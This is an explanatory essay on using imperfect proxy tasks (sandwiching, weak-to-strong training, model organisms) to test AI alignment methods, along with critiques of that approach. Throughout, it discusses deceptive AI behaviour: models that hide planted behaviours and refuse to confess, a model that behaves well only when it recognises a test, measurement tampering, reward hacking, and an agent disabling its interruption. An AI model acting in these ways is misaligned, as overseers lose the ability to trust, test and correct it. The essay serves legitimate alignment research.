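# Imperfect proxy tasks as filters for AI alignment methods

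## Why methods for superhuman AI are tested on stand-in tasks

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of today's methods rely on people to judge a system's work. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. RLHF works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. For some tasks they already cannot, and the number of such tasks will grow as AI systems become more capable. Researchers want methods that still work when people can't judge the answers, and they want to know that these methods work before anything important depends on them.

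Researchers cannot directly test a method for aligning superhuman AI on the problem they designed it for. They test it instead on a *proxy task*, an experiment they can run and score today that resembles the real problem in some respects. The *target problem* is the one the proxy stands for, which here is the alignment of AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge.

### Why the target problem allows no direct test

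*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Suppose a researcher trains this assistant with a method meant to make it honest about its code, then asks whether the code is safe to run, and it says yes. If neither she nor anyone she could consult understands the code well enough to check that answer, she can't tell whether her method worked. Machine learning researchers call the correct answers used to score a model the *ground truth*. The target problem lacks ground truth more or less by definition, since people who had the correct answers could judge the work.

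Developers cannot safely test alignment by putting an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watching whether it does any, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In research on AI capabilities, a team can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and quickly measure again. The corresponding measurement for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a harmful action that nobody wanted, and the harm may be done before developers get the result. The problem already exists on a small scale with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Their wrong actions can be damaging or irreversible, and people who only review the outputs do not reliably catch them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

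Developers can safely train and test a system only in situations where misbehaviour would do limited damage, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where misbehaviour would be catastrophic. If it doesn't, they may not get a second try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He adds that there are fewer safe test situations as systems improve, because a system that is very good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options almost everywhere. Some situations can't be tested for reasons other than danger. For example, nobody can yet observe how a system would behave if its own intelligence increased a great deal.

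People can still draw conclusions about untested situations from tested ones. Carlsmith points out that he can be quite confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one, and that engineers got the moon landing right on the first try that mattered. How safely researchers can do the same for superhuman AI depends on the tests.

### Three kinds of proxy

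Many of the methods that researchers want to test belong to *scalable oversight*, which aims to help people supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge unaided. In debate, for instance, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and a human judge decides whether to accept the answer based on the arguments. Other methods have one model criticise another's output, or break a hard question into parts that a person can check. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, so experiments are the main source of evidence about them.

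*Sandwiching* uses real people as the overseers. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. The non-experts stand in for humanity, and the model stands in for the superhuman system. The non-experts use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without any help from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts check the results, and their judgement serves as the ground truth. The researchers can then revise the technique and repeat the experiment. In one illustration, a language model has absorbed more medical research than any single clinician could,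 along with a good deal of outdated research and ill-informed talk from social media. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. The long-term aim is a technique so dependable that non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without experts to correct them.

Burns and colleagues replaced the human overseer as well. In their design, a small, weak model stands in for people and a large, strong model stands in for the superhuman system. The researchers first fine-tune the weak model on correct answers, which means giving an already trained model further training on one task. The weak model then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune the strong model on those labels to produce the "student". They also fine-tune the original strong model on correct labels to measure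 how well it can do with perfect supervision, and call this result the "ceiling". The correct labels come from datasets whose answers people already know. The student could learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes, but the strong model may already have picked up most of what the task requires, in which case the weak labels only need to draw that knowledge out. When the student outperforms its teacher, as it consistently did in Burns and colleagues' experiments, researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. The design remains in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters teach one with four billion, on judging chat answers, mathematics and code.

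The usual score in these experiments is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, and the student gets 75%. The student has covered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that training on flawed labels worked as well as training on correct ones. A teacher at 60%, a ceiling at 64% and a student at 63% also give 0.75, so PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. Nobody could compute PGR for the target problem, because both the ceiling and the scoring require correct labels.

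The third design concerns a model that hides something, rather than one that knows more than its overseer as in the first two. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding or removing it. The name comes from biology, and the speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to studying a disease in mice. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model which deceives people competently will also escape detection, so researchers should begin with models they have built to be deceptive. They can then check a method's results against their own record of what they planted. For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or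 keeping a secret loyalty to a particular country. They instilled the behaviour with sample conversations or with invented documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess when asked. Another AI model, the investigator, takes the place of the human overseer. It questions the organism with a set of tools and then makes ten guesses, and the test succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The organism stands in for a future system that conceals its aims, and it need not be cleverer than the investigator.

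### Where the stand-ins differ from the target

All three designs differ from the target problem in ways their inventors knew about and wrote down. Many differences between a proxy and its target don't affect whether a method works, but some, called *disanalogies*, could. The important question about a disanalogy is whether it makes the proxy easier or harder than the target.

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their proxy and the real problem that probably make the proxy easier. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, mistakes included, so a superhuman model trained on human judgements might just repeat those judgements. Today's large models have had no comparable practice at predicting small models' output, so they may be less prone to copy a weak teacher's errors. Second, models are pretrained on vast amounts of text before any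 fine-tuning, and that text includes people answering questions much like the ones in the experiments, so a strong model has already seen good performance on the task. No text contains superhuman performance, and knowledge that a model has worked out for itself may be harder to draw out.

Stand-in tasks also let researchers check their methods against correct answers, which someone overseeing a superhuman system would not have. Burns and colleagues did this many times while developing their methods. They kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process, to guard against methods that fit only the data at hand.

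The first sandwiching experiment, by contrast, gave its participants fewer tools than a future overseer might have. To keep things simple, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it or look inside it, and they acknowledge that this rules out many strategies that might otherwise work. The experiment also replaced the experts with the answer keys of two existing tests. One consists of exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. With more time, the "non-experts" in this second task could have answered well, so their handicap was different from being unable to understand the material at all.

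A model organism can be easier to investigate than a realistic model in some ways and harder in others. Researchers who use organisms assume that they are enough like deployed models, but *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes how the training that plants the flaw can undermine that assumption. The training may leave an obvious trace in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A method that reads activations will then find the flaw more easily than it would in a realistic model. The training can also damage the model. One organism examined in the paper had learned to reply with only yes or no and gave no explanation when asked for one, so an investigator had less to go on than with an intact model. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each organism with the model it was made from, and checking that it shows the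 flaw, keeps its general abilities and produces natural-looking output.

How realistic a test is also depends on how the flaw arose. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a range. At the least realistic end are models that researchers explicitly train or prompt to misbehave, which show only that the behaviour is possible. At the most realistic end are models that misbehave after ordinary training, or even after training designed to prevent it.

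Some differences between the stand-in tasks and the real problem could make the tasks either easier or harder, and nobody knows which. Small models today may make different kinds of mistakes from those people will make when they supervise superhuman systems, and it is not obvious which kind is easier for a student model to overcome. Nobody knows yet how superhuman models will be built, either.

### Two ways for a proxy test to mislead

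To decide from a score whether a method passes, researchers have to set a threshold, such as a PGR of 0.8. Either result, pass or fail, can be wrong about how the method would do on the target.

A *false elimination* happens when researchers discard a method because it failed a proxy test, even though it would have worked on the target problem. For example, an oversight technique that depends on retraining the model in small steps cannot work in an experiment where participants may only chat with the model, but the target problem might not have that restriction. False eliminations tend to come from differences that make the proxy harder than the target problem.

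A *false pass* occurs when a method succeeds on the proxy but would fail on the target. Likely causes are differences that make the proxy easier than the target. For instance, Burns and colleagues conjecture that human answers in the pretraining text help prompting methods (which give the model well-chosen instructions or examples) more than they help fine-tuning methods. If they are right, a prompting method could do very well in today's experiments but badly on a task whose answers aren't in the pretraining text.

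Researchers can't detect either error from the proxy score alone, because they would also need to know how the method performs on the target, and they don't. They have to argue from the known differences between the proxy and the target, and they disagree about how much such arguments can establish. The *filter defence* is the argument that a proxy with known disanalogies is still useful because it eliminates methods that fail even under favourable conditions. Its critics worry about what happens to the methods that survive, and about which methods get tested in the first place. The underlying question is what researchers may conclude about the target problem when a method passes or fails a proxy test.

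## The case for using imperfect proxies to eliminate methods

According to the filter defence, a proxy task can differ from the target problem in important ways and still rule out methods, as long as the differences make the proxy easier. A method that fails the easier task will also fail the harder one, so researchers can drop it. The defence gives no reason to think that a method that passes will work.

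### Why the proxy must be easier but need not be similar

For a single method, the argument runs as follows:

1. The proxy is no harder than the target in any respect that matters to the method.
2. So if the method solves the target, it also passes the proxy.
3. The method fails the proxy.
4. So the method does not solve the target.

The inference from 2 and 3 to 4 is *modus tollens*, which is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that the proxy is easier or that the method really failed.

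A swimming coach reasons this way if she turns down a would-be Channel swimmer who can't finish ten lengths of a heated pool. The pool is a poor model of the English Channel, since it has warm water and no tides or ferries. But these differences all make the pool easier, so anyone who can swim the Channel can swim ten lengths, and the coach is right to reject a swimmer who can't. A swimmer who finishes the ten lengths still hasn't faced the Channel's harder conditions. If the coach concluded from the pool test alone that this swimmer was ready, she would be making the mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent, because most people who can swim ten lengths can't swim the Channel.

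The qualifier "in any respect that matters to the method" is important. People float less easily in fresh water than in salt water, so a pool is in one way harder than the sea for a swimmer who relies on floating. Similarly, a proxy can be a fair filter for one alignment method and an unfair one for another. An oversight technique that depends on help from a very capable model may fail today only because researchers don't have such a model, so dropping it for that failure could be a false elimination.

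*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) came close to stating the elimination half of the argument. It tests reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, in grids of at most ten by ten cells, where the agent moves one cell at a time. In one grid, the agent must pass through a corridor to reach a goal, and a cell on the way stops it half the time, much as staff might stop a warehouse robot to prevent a collision. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button, which earns it more reward on average. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they scored it with a second function, hidden from the agent, that reflects this aim.

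Leike and colleagues suggested treating such environments as "minimal safety checks". They argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a real one, where testing is much more complicated. The two learning algorithms they tried, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two scores differed. They had expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with the difference. They also considered the complaint that it is unfair to score an agent on something it can't observe. If so, the proxy might be harder than the target. They replied that real, safety-critical situations will probably be unfair in the same way. This is a good answer, because a proxy can still be used to eliminate methods if the target shares its difficulty.

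Other researchers have stated other parts of the argument. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, studies using a lie detector when training a model on preferences between answers. It says that a scalable oversight method is worth investing in only if it does not become less effective as models become more capable. Researchers can check this without a superhuman model, and the FAR.AI team did so on two families of existing models, one of which runs from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), which has current models simulate aligned and misaligned behaviour, gives the warning about passes, which is that mechanisms that do well may do so only in domains where correct answers are available. Neither paper combines these two points, and nor do Leike and colleagues.

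Researchers also have to check that the proxy is easier than the target, and sometimes they can't tell. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deals with AI systems that make bad results look good by interfering with the measurements people use to judge them. On the datasets about whether computer functions are correct, none of the detection techniques beat the simplest baselines. The researchers did not know whether the techniques or the datasets were at fault. In a realistic case, a failed attempt at tampering might leave strong evidence, but these datasets contained no such cases, so techniques that rely on that evidence had nothing to find. In another respect the test was easier than the target, because the researchers applied no pressure to evade detection. A proxy can therefore be harder than the target in one way and easier in another, and failing it is good evidence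 only against methods that the extra difficulty doesn't affect.

### What a fail and a pass do to the odds

In practice nobody is certain that a proxy is easier in every respect that matters, and a good method can fail through bad luck or a poor implementation. So it helps to put the argument in terms of probability. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate methods, of which 5 would work on the target. A method that would work passes the proxy 95% of the time, and a method that would not work passes 30% of the time. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. On average the results would be:

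| | Pass the proxy | Fail the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work on the target | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Would not work on the target | 28.5 | 66.5 | 95 |
| All methods | 33.25 | 66.75 | 100 |

Before the test, a method picked at random has a 5% chance of working. If it fails the test, the chance drops to 0.25/66.75, or about 0.4%. If it passes, the chance rises to 4.75/33.25, or about 14%, so six out of seven methods that pass still don't work.

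Bayes' rule shows why the fail is so much more informative here:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | method works) / P(result | method does not work)

The odds that a method works start at 1 to 19. Methods that work fail the test 5% of the time and methods that don't work fail it 70% of the time, so failing divides the odds by 14, to 1 to 266. Methods that work pass 95% of the time and the others pass 30% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds by a little over 3, to 1 to 6. The researchers therefore have good reason to drop the methods that failed, but only slightly more reason than before to trust the ones that passed.

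The result depends on both error rates. If working methods passed only 60% of the time, the researchers would discard 2 of the 5, and a method that failed would still have about a 3% chance of working. If working methods passed 95% of the time but the proxy was so easy that 90% of the useless methods passed too, the researchers would lose very few working methods, but about 90 of the 100 methods would survive, and a pass would raise the chance that a method works only from 5% to 5.3%. A useful filter has to be easy enough for good methods to pass and hard enough for most bad ones to fail. The logical version of the argument includes only the condition about good methods, so a proxy can satisfy it and still eliminate few bad methods.

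Using a proxy test as a filter can save researchers much of the work of investigating methods. Suppose a proxy test takes one week and a thorough investigation takes ten. (The investigation can't include a test on the target either, but it might include harder proxies and a study of why the method works.) Investigating all 100 methods would take 1,000 weeks. Testing them all first and investigating only the 33 or so survivors would take about 433 weeks, 100 for the tests and 333 for the investigations. The researchers would lose a quarter of one working method on average, but they would spend about 91 weeks per working method instead of 200. A shorter test would save more time, and the saving would disappear if the test took more than about two-thirds as long as the investigation.

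This matters more when there are many candidate methods, and AI systems can now generate them. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic had copies of its model Claude develop and test their own ideas for raising the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong setup. People could not look closely at everything such a process might produce, so they need a quick, automatic way to discard most of it.

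### Weak-to-strong generalization as a filter

The experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels are probably the clearest case of a proxy that works as a filter. Burns and colleagues ran them on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. The first kind was language tasks from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers a person preferred. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to current alignment practice, because developers who use RLHF first train a reward model on human preferences and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

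Burns and colleagues began with naive fine-tuning, which trains the strong model on the weak labels without correcting their mistakes. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its teacher was roughly at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. In chess, recovery could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. On reward modelling, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller.

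They then tried several remedies. The most successful was an auxiliary *confidence loss*, an extra term in the quantity that training reduces. It reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, although it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning when the student was small. Using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped with chess but brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the human preferences, raised recovery on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. No remedy worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

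Burns and colleagues infer from the naive results that naive RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work. This inference has the same form as the filter defence, because it reasons that a method that learned badly from flawed preference labels in an experiment will probably do badly when people have to supply flawed labels for a superhuman model. The inference holds only if the experiment was no harder than the real task, and the two disanalogies described in the previous section support that assumption.

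Burns and colleagues call one of them *imitation saliency*, meaning that a superhuman model may copy its overseers' mistakes more readily than today's students do. When the gap between teacher and student on reward modelling was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. But larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded agreement. The experiment therefore gave naive fine-tuning some protection against its most obvious failure, copying the teacher's errors, and that protection may be missing when the student is a superhuman model.

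The other disanalogy is *pretraining leakage*, the head start that a strong model gets from reading good answers before the experiment. Burns and colleagues ran a small test on images to see whether the effect depends entirely on leakage. They used an old image classifier to teach models that had never seen a classification label in pretraining, and the students still did much better than their teacher. This is a proof of concept in a different domain, so it does not show how much of the language result comes from leakage.

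Both differences probably make the methods look better than they are. This strengthens the case against naive fine-tuning, which recovered only a tenth of the gap on reward modelling even under favourable conditions. It also weakens the case for the confidence loss, since an unknown part of its 80% may come from those conditions. In the calculation above, the differences would raise the 30% pass rate of methods that don't work and leave the 95% pass rate of methods that do roughly unchanged. Burns and colleagues accordingly call their methods proofs of concept, don't recommend deploying them, and write that strong benchmark performance alone will not give people enough trust in a method for high-stakes use.

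The inference about RLHF is still only probable, because people's mistakes may differ from those of small models. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that naive fine-tuning worked better when the errors were harder to imitate. If human errors are harder to imitate than those of small models, the experiment was too hard in that respect.

A different objection, from a commenter on the post announcing Burns and colleagues' results, is that the experiment eliminates a method nobody would use. If a superhuman model offered two actions that nobody understood, people asked which they preferred would choose more or less at random, and they would know it. The commenter assumed that they would then try something else, such as taking a model that already follows instructions well on tasks people can check and telling it to do a good job and not hurt anyone.

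Given this objection, the method still fails, but the failure rules out only training on labels for the specific task without correcting their errors. The objection is weaker when people are wrong without knowing it. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, expect AI agents to produce alignment research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that nobody detects. People who rated such research highly would have no reason to try something else.

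Burns and colleagues want future work to fix the disanalogies in their setup. Because these make the proxy too easy, fixing them would also make it a stricter filter. Researchers working with Anthropic have since built datasets around three challenges they expect in tasks beyond human supervision. They tested existing techniques, including training on easy tasks in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones, and training without external labels. New methods that combine these approaches or pool several models sometimes did better, but no technique did reliably well on all three challenges. If the target really poses these challenges, this is strong evidence that none of these techniques is ready.

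### What defenders of proxy tasks argue

People who defend proxy tasks rarely do so only because the tasks can eliminate methods. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 mainly because she thought researchers should practise what they eventually need to be good at. Engineers make much of their progress by building prototypes and improving them, and she wanted alignment researchers to be able to do the same. If they work on today's models, they are more likely to encounter serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe and there is time to study what went wrong.

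Cotra also supported theoretical work, but she thought experiments could help with its limits. Theoretical work is often vague, and funders and colleagues find it hard to tell whether a particular paper is progress. In much of it, researchers also look for a single solution that would work even if models generalized from their training in the worst possible way, and such a solution may not exist. A solution that works given how models actually learn may still exist, but researchers would have to study real models to find it. Experiments could also verify or falsify parts of theorists' proposals.

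The filter defence covers only Cotra's point about falsifying proposals. She also drew a conclusion from methods that pass, which the defence does not support. If the same tools helped less capable people match more capable ones across several domains and levels of skill, she saw no particular reason why they should stop working once models became slightly better than the best humans. She was less confident about a model that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. She acknowledged as a weakness that her proposal did not directly target this problem, but she expected milder forms of such behaviour to appear first, when researchers could study them.

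Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, made a more general case for proxy tasks in December 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that researchers very easily fool themselves. They can spend months improving a number without learning whether their technique is useful, as his team did with sparse autoencoders in the first half of 2024. The team now starts from a goal that matters for advanced AI but that nobody can test yet, which it calls a North Star, and then looks for an objective task on today's models that tracks this goal.

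One of Nanda's examples concerns models that recognise when someone is testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests, because it had become much better at noticing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. It then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The North Star is to stop future models from believing they are in a test. The proxy task is to do this with a current model, and researchers can tell from its behaviour whether they have succeeded.

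Nanda sees much of the value of proxy tasks in helping researchers give up sooner. Most research ideas lead nowhere, so researchers need something that "helps you fail fast". His team lets people follow their curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps on an objective task. If they haven't, they try another approach or problem. A filter saves effort in the same way, although the team applies this check to whole lines of research as well as to finished methods.

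The team's criterion for a good proxy task is stricter than the filter defence requires. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star, and if it wouldn't, they need a different task. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could do perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning, so a benchmark made from their lies could easily let such a detector pass. That benchmark would be a bad proxy by the team's criterion, because passing it would be little evidence of progress, but it would still have some use as a filter, since a detector that misses even open admissions is unlikely to catch a model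 that hides its intentions.

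## The case that passing proxy tests creates false confidence

Defenders of the filter admit that a method which passes may not work. Critics think this admission matters more than it seems to. They argue that the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe occur only in AI systems that can deceive or outthink their supervisors. Experiments on weaker systems can't produce those failures, so a method that does nothing to prevent them passes as easily as one that does. Researchers grow more confident as methods pass, even though the passes don't show whether any method prevents the most dangerous failures.

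### Failures that weaker systems do not show

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Like Carlsmith, he stresses that methods tested only on harmless systems will have to work the first time on a lethal one. He accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and he doesn't think alignment is impossible. He writes that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

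Yudkowsky's main example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. A system gains from this only if it understands that people are judging it, and succeeds only if it can predict what they will notice. He reasons that someone who knew nothing else might guess that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, with about half appearing later. That estimate is weak because nobody has seen the full list of problems. Milder, related problems have already appeared, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests that it recognised as tests. This is some evidence that researchers can observe such problems before they become lethal, and also an example of a perfect score that did not come from alignment alone.

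Researchers can try to study late problems early by building them into today's models, as they do with model organisms. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if researchers foresee the problems, manage to produce them early and find solutions that still work on the real versions. Foreseeing the problems is already difficult, and an investigator that finds every behaviour hidden in the *AuditBench* models may still miss a flaw that nobody thought to plant. Finding solutions that carry over may be harder still. Researchers can train a model not to overpower its operators in a toy scenario, but Yudkowsky expects this training to produce a patchwork of local corrections, which would break in a superintelligence "thinking very different thoughts". He offers no experiment to support this prediction.

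Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), expects many alignment properties to break at about the same time, when an AI system's abilities begin to generalize to a wide range of new domains but its alignment does not. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them appetites that served this end in the conditions of the time. Once people were intelligent enough to change those conditions, they invented birth control, which let them have sex without having children.

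One plan Soares discusses would train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers learn as soon as the first one considers deception. He compares this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists decode the visual cortex and can tell quite well what an animal is seeing. Their tools keep working as the animals evolve into primates, and would pass any test up to the point where one species invents language and abstract mathematics. After that, the tools are of little use for reading that species' thoughts about topology.

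Soares also addresses the objection that natural selection never tried to make anyone care about reproduction, whereas AI developers can look for bad goals and train against them. He replies that he has considered many clever ideas of this kind and expects them to fail, and he asks for specific proposals. Other researchers had told him they would change their minds if alignment turned out to be mysteriously hard to train, for example if language models had more trouble with ethical questions than with other questions. Soares answers that his view doesn't predict any such trouble, and that he expects people to get little more evidence in advance than they already have. If so, a good result on a proxy is not evidence for or against his view, and much of his argument depends on the analogy with evolution, which is a single case.

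Some made-up numbers show what follows if late failures of this kind exist. Suppose researchers have 100 methods. Thirty of them avoid every failure that today's models can display, and one in ten avoids the failures that appear only in far more capable systems. Suppose too that a method which avoids today's failures is no more likely than any other to avoid the later ones. On average, 3 of the 100 methods then work. A perfect test on today's models would pass 30 methods, including those 3, so a pass would raise a method's chance of working from 3% to 10%. More tests on today's models could not raise it any further, however strict they were. In general,

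P(method works | it passes) ≤ P(it avoids late failures | it avoids today's failures)

The researchers would still be right to discard the other 70 methods, so critics can accept the filter defence's claim about eliminating methods. They disagree with people like Cotra about the right-hand side of the inequality. Cotra expects that successful techniques will tend to keep working, in which case that side would be high.

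### Passing by hiding the problem

A method that avoids today's failures could even be more likely than others to fail later, if researchers get methods to pass by making problems harder to see. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). A software executive worried about errors pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off, and more and more problems go undetected over time.

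Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards a model for output in which people see nothing wrong. It may fix some problems at first, but the remaining ones tend to be those people overlook. This can happen even with a weak model that doesn't intend to deceive anyone, since training keeps whatever the raters approve. He thinks one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail is that an organisation notices problems in advance and trains its system until people there no longer notice them.

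People miss other problems because they don't know to look for them. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works as promised and publishes the plans. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and running the generator gives him no reason to. Leaded petrol is a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, but a test would have needed decades of large-scale use to reveal the harm it did to people.

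An AI system can point out what people have missed, but they may be unable to tell whether it is right. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder and has two AI advisers. One tells him that the powder will explode, and the other that the process is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which is right, even if the advisers debate in front of him. If the judges in an experiment on debate as an oversight method know enough to follow the arguments, passing it provides little evidence about whether debate works for judges who lack that knowledge.

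Wentworth argues that if people can align AI by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, they will probably do so and survive. Research meant to prevent extinction should therefore concentrate on the cases where this process fails. Proxy tests are part of the process, so on this view they are most useful in cases where people would probably survive anyway. But Wentworth's division is too sharp, because researchers can sometimes find a way to test part of a problem that had seemed untestable. Model organisms are an attempt to do this for deception.

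### The 2021 comments on sandwiching

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both commented on sandwiching when Cotra published her proposal, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). They were more favorable to it than one might expect from their general arguments.

Wentworth thought any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, since their outputs would be optimized to look good to people, including investors. He found sandwiching the most promising part of the proposal because it addresses this problem directly. Still, he gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve it in a way that carries over between domains without major conceptual progress on *outer alignment*, the problem of giving a system the right objective to train on. He also expected many readers to overlook the ban on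 expert help, without which sandwiching would not be interesting. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have emphasized the ban more.

Cotra and Wentworth disagreed about how hard the problem is. Cotra said people had not yet put much effort into it and thought it could be anywhere from pretty easy to very hard. Wentworth thought similar problems already provided plenty of evidence. For centuries, business owners who know nothing about law have had to write contracts with lawyers who don't know what the owners want, and he would still expect an owner with legal expertise to end up with a much better contract. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well. That is too expensive for most contracts, but AI might make it affordable, for instance by using many copies of a model to do the equivalent of a year's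 thinking. Sandwiching experiments are meant partly to find out whether such a scheme works.

Wentworth still expected the experiments to be valuable, because he thought failed attempts might lead directly to some conceptual progress. He hoped researchers would learn why a method failed, which they don't need to know to use a proxy as a filter.

Cotra summed up Yudkowsky's comments on a draft as "cautious relative optimism". He saw sandwiching as a possible way into a problem he considered much more important, which is how people who can be fooled by some outputs can use a system that searches for outputs better than they do, without it finding ones that fool them. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, then have people who are harder to fool review the results. Yudkowsky allowed that this might test the method, as long as researchers didn't try too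 many times or use too capable a system. He also assumed that the system would not anticipate the second group.

It is easy to underestimate how much repeated tries weaken a proxy test. Suppose a technique doesn't work, but has a 2% chance of producing answers that fool the experts too. A single trial would rarely mislead anyone. But if researchers revise the technique 50 times without making it work, and the chance stays the same each time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version passes. With a more capable system, the 2% would be higher. Sandwiching was meant to let researchers revise a technique and try again, but a pass becomes weaker evidence the more they do so. New tasks and new experts would help, but only if the new experts don't share the old ones' blind spots.

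### Whether results in vitro carry over

In December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture debated how far laboratory results would hold for deployed systems. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, in advance. He also thought they could measure whether they were reducing it in a way that should carry over to an attempt by AI systems to seize power. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to pursue its own aims later. He thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in the same way, if it arises at all.

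Alfour did not think good behaviour in the laboratory would carry over to systems that learn new things and act in the real world. Such systems will be able to store information and do work outside the model, such as in notes on the internet. A tool that reads only the model's internal numbers could then miss much of the whole system's knowledge. Alfour expected changes in how systems represent knowledge to come too late for anyone to study them properly, and he expected such changes to lead to catastrophe.

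Christiano asked why the change should come so late. He argued that models start representing information in new ways all the time, so researchers can produce such changes on purpose and test whether their tools still work. He also recommended choosing methods that have no particular reason to fail just when systems become dangerous. For example, if a method works only as long as a model can't distinguish a staged temptation from a real one, researchers can check whether current models can do so.

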